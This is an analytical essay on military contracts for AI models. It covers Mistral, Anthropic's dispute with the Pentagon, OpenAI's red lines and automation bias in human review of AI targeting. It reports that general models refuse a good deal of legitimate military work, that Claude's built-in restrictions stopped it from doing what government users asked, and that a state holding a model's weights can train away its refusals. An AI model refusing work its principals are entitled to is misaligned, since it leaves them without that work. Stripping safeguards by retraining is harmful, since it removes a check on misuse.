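Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, has spoken more openly about the principle. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he said on 28 May in an interview for AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). He thought a defence ministry had far more legitimacy than a supplier to make those choices, and asked who Mistral was to tell soldiers what they were allowed to do, but he accepted responsibility for choosing customers. At the time, the company had active contracts with the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg forces, and defence accounted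 for 10 to 15 per cent of its revenue.

These remarks make it unlikely that Mistral insisted on exclusions in the French agreement. Mensch also promised guardrails, but described their purpose as ensuring "that the model behaves the way you've told it to". Guardrails of this kind protect the customer from malfunctions but do not prevent the customer from using the model to harm others.

### The Pentagon, Anthropic and OpenAI

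Anthropic took the opposite position with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The company relaxed its terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused on 26 February. On 3 March he declared its model, Claude, a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

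Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one designation, calling the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless", according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld another by two votes to one, under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority did not require a bad motive, only that Anthropic could manipulate how Claude functioned and so deny the department its use. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government disliked.

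On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

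OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. The contract language it includes nevertheless allows "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law and established safety protocols. OpenAI relies heavily on technical control. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, and the company operates and updates the safety software.

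The Intercept (2026) doubted that outsiders could ever check whether the limits hold. The promise on weapons also has two versions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first described the principle as "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems". An army could satisfy that by naming a responsible officer, but the published red line forbids directing such weapons at all.

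In September, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) revealed that the Pentagon had asked the company for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the signed contract (Direct Message News, *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract*, 2026). Such a request can have a legitimate purpose, since general models refuse a good deal of legitimate military work. But refusals are also one of the few limits a developer can build into the model.

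| | Mistral | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No known exclusion for military customers | Contractual ban | Red line against directing them |
| Surveillance | Privacy rule on its own platform | Ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Red line against mass domestic surveillance |
| Enforcement | None known on a customer's machines | Contract terms and restrictions trained into the model | Cloud only, with the company's own safety software |
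| Latest state | French terms unpublished | Excluded under the 2018 law; rehearing request pending on 20 November | Agreement reached; outsiders cannot verify compliance |

### Whether a supplier's limits survive the handover of weights

When a state holds the weights, it can train away a model's refusals and leave out the supplier's filters. A contractual ban would still bind the ministry, but Mistral would have almost no way to discover a breach on a secret network. OpenAI's arrangement supports this argument, because the company's method of checking compliance with its red lines depends on keeping the models in the cloud.

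The American appeals court's reasoning, however, suggests that holding a copy of a model protects a ministry from losing that model but not from the supplier's choices about the next one. Anthropic argued that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" in Claude. The judges replied that the company shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked.

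Both arguments are sound, but they apply over different periods. In the short run, the French ministry can do almost anything it likes with a model it holds. Over several years it will want new versions, engineers and support, and Mistral could attach conditions to all three. A supplier that wanted limits would therefore have some leverage even after handing over the weights, though Mistral's position is that it does not want to use it.

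### Who should set the limits

Mensch's argument about legitimacy is strong because voters can remove a government but not a software company's board, and a supplier that could veto military operations would hold a power nobody gave it. The majority in Washington similarly held that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks. France has another reason to agree, since it chose Mistral partly to escape dependence on foreign companies' decisions.

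However, a supplier that refuses to sell for a certain purpose does not control the army, since a government that dislikes the supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. The word "lawful" also settles little where the law has few rules, as is the case for using AI to analyse data that the state collected legally.

The argument from elections is also stronger when voters and their representatives know the limits. French deputies and senators can question the minister, and the doctrine on autonomous weapons is public, but the terms of use in the Mistral agreement are not, so democratic control of the agreement currently depends mainly on trusting the minister. The ministry could publish a list of excluded purposes without revealing secrets about its networks or operations.

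Soldiers are a further safeguard because French law requires them to refuse a manifestly illegal order. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) connects Anthropic's demand for a human in the kill chain with the protection of democracy. A model retrained never to refuse would not resist an illegal order, so the duty to refuse falls on the people who remain, and the safeguard depends on whether they still examine the model's output.

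### Relying too readily on the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice without enough checking. It leads people to act on wrong advice or to miss a problem because the computer did not flag it. The second error could occur with software that, according to the Ministère des Armées, sorts underwater sounds so that the Navy's acoustic analysts can concentrate on the useful ones. If the software discards the faint trace of a submarine, the analyst may never hear it and so have no chance to correct the mistake.

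Experiments have found the effect for decades. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report events, the students who had it missed far more of these events than those using only the instruments. Her group later found that adding a second person did not solve the problem, but making people answerable for the accuracy of their decisions helped.

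Very short courses on AI may lead officers to rely on it too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a human or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it somewhat, while those who knew slightly more relied on it too much. The effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so trained officers might do better.

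In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three airmen. A Pentagon review found that the system worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust it. In 2024, the magazine +972 reported, citing anonymous Israeli officers, that some officers had spent about 20 seconds approving each target an AI system proposed. The Israeli military disputed the account.

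Human review also cannot catch errors in the data if the reviewer sees only the data the machine used. Several sources blamed Palantir's Maven for the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Le Gleut and colleagues cite the case to show the harm that faulty or outdated data can cause, without judging who was responsible. If a database still lists a school as a barracks, an officer who checks the proposed target against that database will approve it.

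"Human validation" therefore requires a reviewer with a source of information that the model did not use, such as a recent image or a call to the patrol. The reviewer also needs enough time for each proposal. At five minutes each, one person can handle no more than twelve an hour. Reviewers must also be free to reject a proposal without having to justify the delay more thoroughly than they would a strike.

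The order of work matters too. In a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier meals, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice when, for example, they had to decide before seeing the computer's answer than when they were only given explanations. Participants liked the more effective methods least, so a headquarters that chose software by user satisfaction might pick a less effective design.

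The forces could measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting some in exercises. Suppose a model makes 500 proposals and ten are wrong. Catching eight of the ten would reduce the error rate from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent, while catching only one would reduce it to 1.8 per cent. In the second case, reviewers would need fewer proposals, more time or better independent information before anyone relied on their approval.
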